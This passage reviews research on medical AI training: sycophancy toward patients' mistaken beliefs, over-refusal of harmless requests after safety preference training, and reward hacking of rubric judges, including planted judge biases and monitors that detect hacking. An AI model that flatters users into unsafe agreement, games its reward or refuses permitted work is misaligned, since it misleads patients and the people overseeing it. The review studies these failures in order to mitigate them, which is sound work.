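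A made-up example shows how the weights can do this. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs ratings, while the reassuring answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the reward, A wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up 50%, B wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even though the answers and their scores on each signal are the same.

The timing of the feedback matters too. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, as quoted in a post on its community forum, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". A patient who reads that her chest tightness is probably a strained muscle may click thumbs-up that evening. If she has a heart attack a week later, her positive rating is still in the training data.

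OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The signal therefore probably contributed, but this is unproven.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users liked it, as expected of a model trained to earn users' approval. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured it. OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy and said that behaviour problems could block a launch even when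 user data looked good.

Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably comes from how developers train these models. The review gives the example of a patient who fears having caught HIV from a door handle. An agreeable model may list unlikely routes of infection and offer comfort, whereas a therapist would help the patient test the fear.

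Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, a quality people tend to like. They asked the original and warmer versions the same questions, with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt. This separates errors the belief caused from those the model would have made anyway. The warmer models were less accurate and more likely to affirm the mistaken belief. Preferring answer B for its kindness could therefore affect more than tone.

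### How easily do models give way to patients?

In early medical tests, models often deferred to users who were wrong. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, gave models illogical requests about drugs. The models initially complied with up to nearly 100% of them, according to *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*. In EchoBench, a 2025 test with medical images, a confident user asked models to confirm a wrong answer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Specialist models such as LLaVA-Med exceeded 95%, although some of them were simply failing to follow instructions.

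Newer models do better in a single exchange but often give in when the patient persists. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief over five turns. The patient first asks about the belief, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and family, and to articles or videos, and finally demands agreement. On average, the 20 models tested agreed with the belief in 5.9% of answers at the first turn, 58.5% at the second and 75.7% at the last.

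The models therefore usually gave safe advice at first, so a test with one question per patient would have missed the problem. GPT-5.4-Mini did best. It agreed unsafely in 21.9% of its answers, but still did so at least once in half of its conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed unsafely in 66.1% of its answers. Models were most vulnerable when patients with worrying symptoms resisted seeking care, as in the chest-tightness example.

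An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from about 58% to 44%. When Joy and Farhan let four models reason before answering, the first unsafe answer came later in three of them but sooner in the fourth. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged all the answers. It agreed well with two human annotators, though they checked conversations with only one of the models.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients could change a model's diagnosis without supplying any new medical information. A simulated patient described a case, and the model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Over three more turns, the patient insisted on a different condition, which was either a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, or one the researchers had invented, such as "Avernex syndrome".

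Across nine models and 1,391 cases, the patient's wrong belief became the leading diagnosis 23.2% of the time. With a plausible alternative, the average was 32.1%. It was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the models behind the free versions of their companies' assistants at the time of the study. But models also switched to diagnoses that nobody had suggested:

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a plausible alternative | Adopted an invented disease |
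|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations when patients expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease. The most persuasive patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors kept dismissing, and models adopted their belief 43.0% of the time. It is reasonable for models to reconsider sometimes, since patients know things about themselves that a case description leaves out. But when patients suggested a plausible alternative, every model became less accurate on exam-style cases, by between 11 and 32 percentage points. The two newest commercial models each lost about 12 points.

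MedGemma is a medically trained version of Gemma, so medical training seems to have helped, unlike in EchoBench. Joy and Farhan found the same pattern, but their results for the small 4B versions are a reason for caution. Unsafe agreement fell from 67.9% of answers for Gemma to 46.2% for MedGemma, but clearly safe answers rose only from 16.4% to 20.2%. Ambiguous answers made up most of the difference.

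Neither study tested whether preference training caused the sycophancy, because neither compared models before and after it. If preference pairs teach a model to agree with the patient, balancing the pairs should help. For example, in half the pairs about chest tightness, the patient could wrongly insist on a strained muscle, and in the other half she could rightly suspect her heart. The better answer would then disagree with the patient as often as it agreed, so agreement would no longer predict which answer was preferred. Using only pairs with mistaken patients might teach the model to contradict patients even when they are right.

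### Learning to refuse

An imbalance of this kind may explain a result in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained four small models over five rounds to refuse harmful medical requests, such as asking how to falsify records to justify a prescription. In each round, a model answered thousands of requests, and a judge marked each answer as accepting, cautious or refusing. The researchers then trained the model with KTO on single answers, followed by DPO on pairs of answers. The version that did better on a separate set of requests went on to the next round.

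A model earns a full point on the safety score for answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one. A cautious answer earns a full point if the request is mildly harmful and half a point if moderately harmful. Nghiem and colleagues report improvements of up to 42%, the largest being for Meditron-8B, a medical version of Llama, whose score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 after one round. In that round, the share of harmless requests that it refused or answered with needless caution also rose, from 17% to 79%.

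Only about 22% of the requests were harmless, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.78. Meditron could therefore have made most of its improvement without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training requests had a similar mix, so training would also have mostly rewarded a general habit of refusing.

The other models did not react in the same way. The table follows the version that each round selected, with GPT-4o-mini judging the results:

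| Model | Judge during training | Safety score, round 1 → 5 | Harmless requests refused or answered with caution, round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | Itself | 0.67 → 0.81 | 19% → 22% |
| Llama-8B | Itself | 0.70 → 0.74 | 19% → 28% |
| Mistral-7B | Itself | 0.59 → 0.62 | 17% → 18% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3B, trained to judge | 0.64 → 0.80 | 23% → 33% |
| Meditron-8B | Itself | 0.78 → 0.82 | 81% → 53% |
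| Meditron-8B | Llama-3B | 0.67 → 0.70 | 18% → 21% |

Llama-3B became much safer with few extra wrongful refusals. Mistral barely changed when it judged itself. It improved considerably with an outside judge, but also refused more harmless requests. With Llama-3B as its judge, Meditron avoided most of its wrongful refusals, though its safety score was lower. Self-judgement could also be badly wrong. By the last round, Llama-8B was refusing or hedging on 74% of harmless requests according to its own judgements, but only 28% according to GPT-4o-mini's.

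No clinicians labelled the training answers, so the study shows how preference methods perform with a judge's labels, not what physicians prefer. It also suggests that developers should report wrongful refusals alongside any safety score, such as refusing to tell a patient how to get copies of her father's medical records when he has consented.

### Preferences from one field, used in another

A hospital might collect preferences in cardiology and then use the model in other departments. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied this kind of move outside medicine. In one experiment, they trained models on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles as well. The table shows how often a judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to one written by a person:

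| SFT before preference training | Preference training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Reddit | GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Reddit | DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% |
| None | DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reddit and news | DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% |

After the same SFT stage, DPO did much better than GRPO on Reddit and much worse on news. DPO had apparently learned more about what makes a good Reddit summary in particular. The SFT data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Adding news articles to the SFT stage raised DPO's result on news by 30 points, even though all the preferences still came from Reddit. Even the worst of these versions did better on news than the original model.

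The researchers also tried creating preference pairs for the new field. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, write news summaries, and labelled these as preferred to the original human ones. DPO on these pairs reached 78.5% on news, and a tenth of the data worked almost as well. However, the trained models' summaries of any one article became nearly identical in meaning. Every pair favoured the larger model's writing over a person's, so training passed on its habits along with whatever made its summaries good. Karouzos and colleagues recommend the method where reliability matters more than variety.

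In a second experiment, researchers trained models on preferences from an engineering forum and tested them on cooking questions. The scores hardly changed between the two, but the answers suggest that the preferences did not transfer well. When asked whether the vegetables under a roast turkey add flavour, a model trained on engineers' preferences explained how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and oven fires. The judge tended to accept such answers as helpful because they were clear and logical. One example cannot show how common this was, but a clinic that relied on a similar judge might not notice that its model gave anxious patients answers suited to cardiologists.

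### Do neutral conversations pass on opinions?

People who label answers also have opinions about politics, religion and family life. If these opinions show in small habits of style, a model might pick them up from conversations about other subjects. Research from Anthropic in 2025 made this seem possible. A model trained to favour owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers began to favour owls too.

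In a small experiment, researchers used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 preference pairs from people in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). They used only neutral conversations, excluding those about values or controversial topics. They then compared each model's answers to international opinion surveys with the answers people had given in each country.

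The models did not take on the opinions of the people who trained them. The British and American models matched their own countries slightly better than the others, and the Chilean and Mexican models slightly worse, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. All four were closest to British and American opinion, probably because of what the original model had learned before the experiment. Their styles differed slightly. For example, the American model used more colons and the British one used more question marks. A program that tried to tell these two apart by style was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

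This evidence is reassuring but limited. The model was tiny and there were few pairs, so a weak effect could have been missed. For a hospital, the more likely risk is that labellers who mean to judge clarity will favour answers that match their own medical opinions, such as how readily to prescribe antibiotics, and the model will learn those opinions.

### Inspecting the pairs before training

Balancing pairs works only for qualities that a developer has thought of. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes how to look for others using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. These methods find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. Before training, a developer can review the concepts, decide which ones the model should learn, and change the data or the reward accordingly. The researchers report that this exposed undesirable signals in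 existing preference data and reduced unintended learning. In a hospital's data, such a check might reveal that the preferred answers were consistently more reassuring, and physicians could then decide whether they had meant to reward that.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu (2026) instead makes each label traceable from the start. A language model classifies a request and its possible answers by a fixed list of attributes. Written rules turn those attributes into a verdict on each answer, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which answer wins. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored record without rerunning the language model. For the chest-tightness pair, the record might show that A won because the request described a possible heart symptom and only A urged a prompt assessment.

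The language model produced usable records for 192 of 200 requests, and Lyu used 465 preference pairs of this kind to train a model with DPO. The record makes a label reproducible but not necessarily correct. If the language model had misclassified the chest tightness as a muscle strain, the rules would have produced the wrong label every time, so Lyu recommends checking the attributes separately. The method is a form of explicit specification because someone must choose the attributes and write the rules.

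## What goes wrong when a model is trained to satisfy written criteria?

With written criteria, a model does not have to infer why an expert preferred an answer. But reinforcement learning trains the model to produce whatever scores well, and a poor answer can score well in two ways.

The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer does not meet. The physician's rubric for chest tightness gives 4 points for listing emergency signs. A lenient judge might award those points to an answer with only the advice "get emergency help if things become serious", although the patient still wouldn't know which signs to watch for.

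The criteria may also leave out something that matters, either by oversight or because experts cannot put it into words. Suppose another answer meets every positive criterion but says that a normal pulse rules out heart trouble and puts the advice to get assessed after ten paragraphs about diet. No criterion covers the false statement or the delay, so even a perfectly accurate judge would give this answer 15 out of 15.

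An occasional undeserved point does little harm in a test, but during training GRPO reinforces the answers that receive such points, so the model writes more answers like them.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Any difference between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from the judging rather than the rubric.

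On the original model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it was too generous more often than too strict. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges' errors, concludes that rubric judges err mostly by crediting criteria that the answer doesn't meet.

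To see what training was teaching the model, Mahmoud and colleagues tested it every 25 steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = (points for new credits that the whole panel rejects) / (points for all new credits)

For example, suppose the model's latest answer about chest tightness earns 5 new points for urging prompt assessment and 4 for listing emergency signs, but all three panel models mark the emergency signs as absent. The rate for this answer is 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

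| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine with the weak judge, so larger models were just as prone to the problem.

The rates cover only new credits. They count a credit as wrong only when the panel is unanimous, so the true share of wrong credits may be higher. Part of the rise may also come from the judge's ordinary mistakes, which make up a larger share of new credits once a model stops improving and earns fewer deserved ones.

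HealthBench, which the researchers did not use in training, gives separate evidence of a decline. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The paper reports that the weak-judge model lost a quarter of its gain, but the published scores imply about a fifth. That model still finished well above its starting point. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

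### How undeserved points arise

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly awarded credits, then grouped the explanations into three kinds. The examples here illustrate these kinds using chest tightness.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It names one emergency sign when the criterion asks for several |
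| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | "Don't ignore this" counts as urging a prompt assessment |
| The judge accepts something related but different | 29.4% | A general description of heart disease counts as explaining the likely causes |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Both judges were already instructed to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting long criteria into shorter ones might help more than giving the judge another warning, though the study did not test this.

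Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, examine an extreme case they call vacuous credit, in which the judge awards points even though the response completely lacks the required information or action. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent (a tube that holds an artery open) and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the points.

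Fan and Yoon tested how much judges depend on the required content by having GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers from training, deleting whatever met a particular criterion and leaving the general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the figures were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the figure by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did.

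To address this, MetaRubric has the judge score the answer from 0 to 1 on three questions for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports its claims. The credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three scores. An answer that lists no emergency signs would therefore earn almost nothing on a criterion that requires them, even if the judge gave it a high score for satisfying the criterion. MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria during training, gives more weight to requirements the model keeps failing, and adds copies of questions with one important fact changed.

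Compared with GRPO using a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised three small models' accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with fixed answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. Their accuracy scores on HealthBench Hard rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the evidence checks reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's 2.5-point gain by 1.2 points.

Other reinforcement learning algorithms achieved much of the same improvement without these changes. MetaRubric beat the best of them by 0.2 to 1.8 points on PubMedQA, and one of them did slightly better than MetaRubric on HealthBench Hard with the 4-billion-parameter model. MetaRubric also makes training much more complicated, and a hospital could not avoid this complexity by reusing the finished rubric. When Fan and Yoon retrained the model using only the final version of the rubric, the model achieved just 5% of the full method's gain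 on HealthBench Hard.

A judge can also give undeserved credit when one criterion depends on another. If the chest-tightness rubric also gave points for explaining why the emergency signs matter, an answer might earn those points without naming any signs. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of such dependencies for each question and adjusts a criterion's credit according to whether its prerequisites are met. It reports better results on several benchmarks, but a person or model has to work out the dependencies.

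### Does a good judge have to be expensive?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that paying for the strongest judge available is often unnecessary. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on legal and financial tasks, using up to twelve judges, and had three frontier models score the results. Grading the answers to 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with the open model Gemma 4 26B. Models trained with Gemma as judge scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. An even cheaper way of choosing judges gave an average loss of 2.7 points, but the loss reached 6.2 points on one HealthBench test.

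A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict how well training would go. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok. Training with one weak judge left the smallest model below its starting score. The 8-billion-parameter model also fell below its starting score when it graded itself, although the larger model in Ye and colleagues' study had improved through self-grading.

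These results conflict less with Mahmoud and colleagues' than they seem to, because a cheap judge can still be capable, and Gemma 4 is much newer than GPT-4o-mini. But Plesner and colleagues scored the trained models only with rubrics, so they could not detect harm that the rubrics don't measure.

### When to stop training

With a weak judge, the training score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. A panel of frontier models can reveal this, but it is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues' "self-internalization gap" needs no judge. It measures how closely the model, without seeing the rubric, has come to answering as it would with the rubric in its prompt:

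1. Put a question's rubric in the prompt and sample ten answers from the model in training.
2. Calculate the probability that the same model gives each answer with the rubric in the prompt, and again without it.
3. Take the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, per token, and average it over all the answers to 300 questions.

gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, C)] per token

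Here *y* is an answer that the model wrote with the criteria *C* in its prompt, and *x* is the question. If the average log-probability per token of *y* is −0.9 without the criteria and −0.6 with them, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to follow the criteria without having them in its prompt.

In all four runs, the gap rose and fell closely with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In medicine with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250, but the training judge's score was still rising at the end of the run. A developer could therefore save the model regularly and keep the version whose gap was closest to zero.

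In the same measurements, the panel gave the untrained medical model a score of 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric for each question. After training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. It could already meet most of the criteria when they were in the prompt, but had not learned to meet them otherwise. A clinic would not have a rubric for each question, so it could put only general criteria, such as Health-SCORE's, in the prompt.

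In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench Hard, a stronger judge's score for the model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. As a remedy, they remove a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each step, scoring all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time.

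Between steps 400 and 600, removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score from 28.2% to 30.1%. In science, the gain was 7 points. This method, called dropout, is easy to add and needs no extra grading. It slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and it hardly changes the peak, which was 31.5% with dropout. A developer who already stops training at the right time would gain little. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the sampled answers averaged 27.0%, which was worse than leaving the rubric alone.

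### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a model has exploited, or when it began. To make both detectable, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset. One judge scored each answer normally, and another added a bonus if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain layout.

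The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The model began exploiting the bonus for blessings at step 68 and the bonus for self-praise at step 460. Across the six runs, exploitation tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. If this pattern holds more widely, models will tend to exploit a judge's bias toward kind closing sentences sooner than a bias toward self-praise.

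Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log, compares early answers with late ones and reports when the hacking began. Without access to the planted bonuses, the best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined a fixed sample of steps one at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The developer still has to fix the reward.

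### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

None of these checks would help if the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing. To test for that, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with the original model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

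| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The self-internalization gap did not reveal this. With the strong judge, it kept moving towards zero until the end of training, which is expected of a measure that uses the rubric as the ideal.

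The judges without rubrics still had written instructions, which included definitions of the first five qualities in the table and a direction to pay special attention to false claims. Concision was one of the qualities, which put the trained model at a disadvantage because its answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's. No physicians compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, the same training lowered the overall rating only from 4.64 to 4.41, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions.

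Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer should include and too little to what it should avoid. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the points, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' safety rating fell slightly. Adding "see your doctor" to the end of answer B would earn credit for a disclaimer without telling the patient how soon to go.

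The evidence for this explanation is correlational. As the model met more of the "containing" criteria on a given question, its answers got longer and made more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the answers seem to have gained errors mainly by making more claims. A direct test would compare a model trained on these rubrics with one trained on rubrics with more penalties, but the researchers did not run this test.

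### Missing penalties or added-up points?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal but attributed it to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for missing the most important advice. The researchers tested this explanation before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the sum with ProRubric, their method, which awards points only for complete groups of criteria.

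| Edit to the answer | Sum of points | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the reward was a sum, deleting the key advice changed it no more than paraphrasing did. An answer about chest tightness could receive a higher reward if its advice to get assessed was replaced with a passing mention of acid reflux.

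Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in the text. The model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,300 characters and met both.

Other changes did not solve the problem. Making the answers 42% shorter or tripling the weight of critical criteria barely affected appropriateness, which measures whether an answer gets the main decision right. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved most of the appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning. Stopping early would not have helped much either, because in a repeat of the experiment appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, long before step 200, where Mahmoud and colleagues saw the HealthBench score peak.

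ProRubric recovered more than a third of the appropriateness that the 4-billion-parameter model lost under the sum, and about half of what the 8-billion-parameter model lost. The grouping happens once, before training, so it adds no computation when patients use the model. The researchers did not measure how it affects the amount of computation the judge needs. The smaller model's answers were still more than three times as long as before training, because points from different groups still add up. Scores on ResearchQA, a science test that rewards broad coverage, were 1 to 2 points lower than with the sum.

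These experiments are stronger evidence about the cause than Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations, because they keep the questions and criteria the same and change only how the points are combined. But another result in the same study suggests that missing criteria matter too. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as ProRubric did. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric raised it to 43.1. The new criterion is almost the same as what the appropriateness test measures, which made improvement on that test unusually easy, but even with both changes the model scored below the 54.1 it had before training.

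A developer can also look for such omissions before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric at that stage and describes this as complementary to measures such as dropout, which leave them in place.

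## Can criteria be recovered from feedback?

Experts who write a rubric can include only what they think of. They could instead choose between answers, have a language model propose criteria that would explain the choices, and then correct those criteria. *Towards Spec Learning* used such inferred criteria to write a prompt. But an inferred criterion can predict choices without being the reason for them.

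### Constitutional AI in reverse

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to label pairs of answers. It starts from labelled pairs and looks for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to the same labels. Much as in *Towards Spec Learning*, a language model first proposes principles that would explain each choice, and a program keeps one from each group of similar principles. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and records which answer the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct labels minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

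If the criterion "choose the answer that lists emergency signs" applies to 30 of 100 pairs and is right on 26, it scores 26 − 4 = 22. If "choose the shorter answer" applies to all 100 and is right on 58, it scores 58 − 42 = 16. Both criteria could end up on the final list.

To test a list of principles, Findeis and colleagues put it in a judge's prompt and counted how often the judge's choices matched people's labels on new pairs. Because a judge may agree with people even without the list, they also reversed all the labels in a dataset of general preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without any principles, and with 66% after receiving principles inferred from 65 pairs. The principles therefore gave the judge information about the choices, although it still disagreed with a third of the labels. Leaving out the testing and filtering steps made the results worse on every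 dataset they tried.

### Physicians and lay users

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to medicine in *ClinAlign*. They gathered 103,575 questions with pairs of answers from public preference collections, mainly Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous models' answers. They then used GPT-5.1 to pick out 7,034 medical questions. These pairs already had labels, mostly from general users, but three physicians relabelled each one.

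All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, compared with the 25% that coin flips would give. They split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians matched the original users' labels only 60% to 64% of the time. The reported kappa of 0.47 is higher than these percentages would normally give for a choice between two options, so the physicians may also have been able to call a tie.

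Lyu and colleagues attribute the lower match with users to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. Noise in the users' labels could explain part of it, because people often disagree about such pairs. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at about 65%. The gap between physicians and users is also smaller than the disagreement among the physicians themselves. On 44.8% of the pairs, a third of the physicians had rejected the majority choice that a rubric had to explain.

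### From choices to 119 principles

GPT-5.1 read each question, both answers and the majority's choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. It was instructed to phrase them positively, so a warning about a relative's heart tablets might become "tells the patient to take only their own medicines". Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that rubrics made up mostly of things to include helped cause long, error-prone answers.

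A physician then flagged wrong, unclear or missing criteria, and a second physician had to approve the revised rubric. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. The 111 physicians spent 632.2 hours in total, at a cost of $15,172.80. Each rubric took about 5.4 minutes, shared between at least two reviewers, and cost about $2.16. The physicians who checked answers for ProMedical-Bench took about half an hour per case. A reviewer can spot a wrong criterion in a few minutes, but has little time to work out which criteria are missing.

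To reuse the criteria on new questions, Lyu and colleagues sorted them by how urgent the question was, how much information was missing, whether the user was a health professional, and which of 21 tasks the user wanted done. A program grouped similar criteria, GPT-5.1 summarised each group, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 principles. The chest-tightness question would count as possibly urgent and from a layperson. One principle for possibly urgent questions is to give ordered next steps in calm language, including when and where to seek care. For each new question, GPT-5.1 turns the matching principles, about 23 on average, into a rubric.

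### Results for a small model

Lyu and colleagues first tried imitation. They had GPT-5.1 write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, given the question's rubric, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 9,000 answers by supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement. They concluded that the model had memorised the rubrics' requirements without learning to generalise.

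They then trained the model with GRPO, using rubric scores from Qwen3-32B as the reward. The two right-hand columns below come from LLMEval-Med, a separate benchmark based on patient records and expert-written scenarios.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, all questions | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
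| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Made from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Made from the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

Uncorrected draft rubrics account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained on HealthBench Hard with physician-corrected rubrics. The corrections helped more on HealthBench as a whole, where they added 4.1 points. Lyu and colleagues say the corrections made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the model trained on uncorrected drafts scored higher on safety and ethics.

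The principles beat the physicians' own rubrics on HealthBench but, with the same 7,034 questions, did worse on all five other measures in the study, including reasoning and safety. HealthBench may favour the principles because it sorts questions by whether the uncertainty is reducible (the user could supply the missing information) or irreducible, and the principles use the same division.

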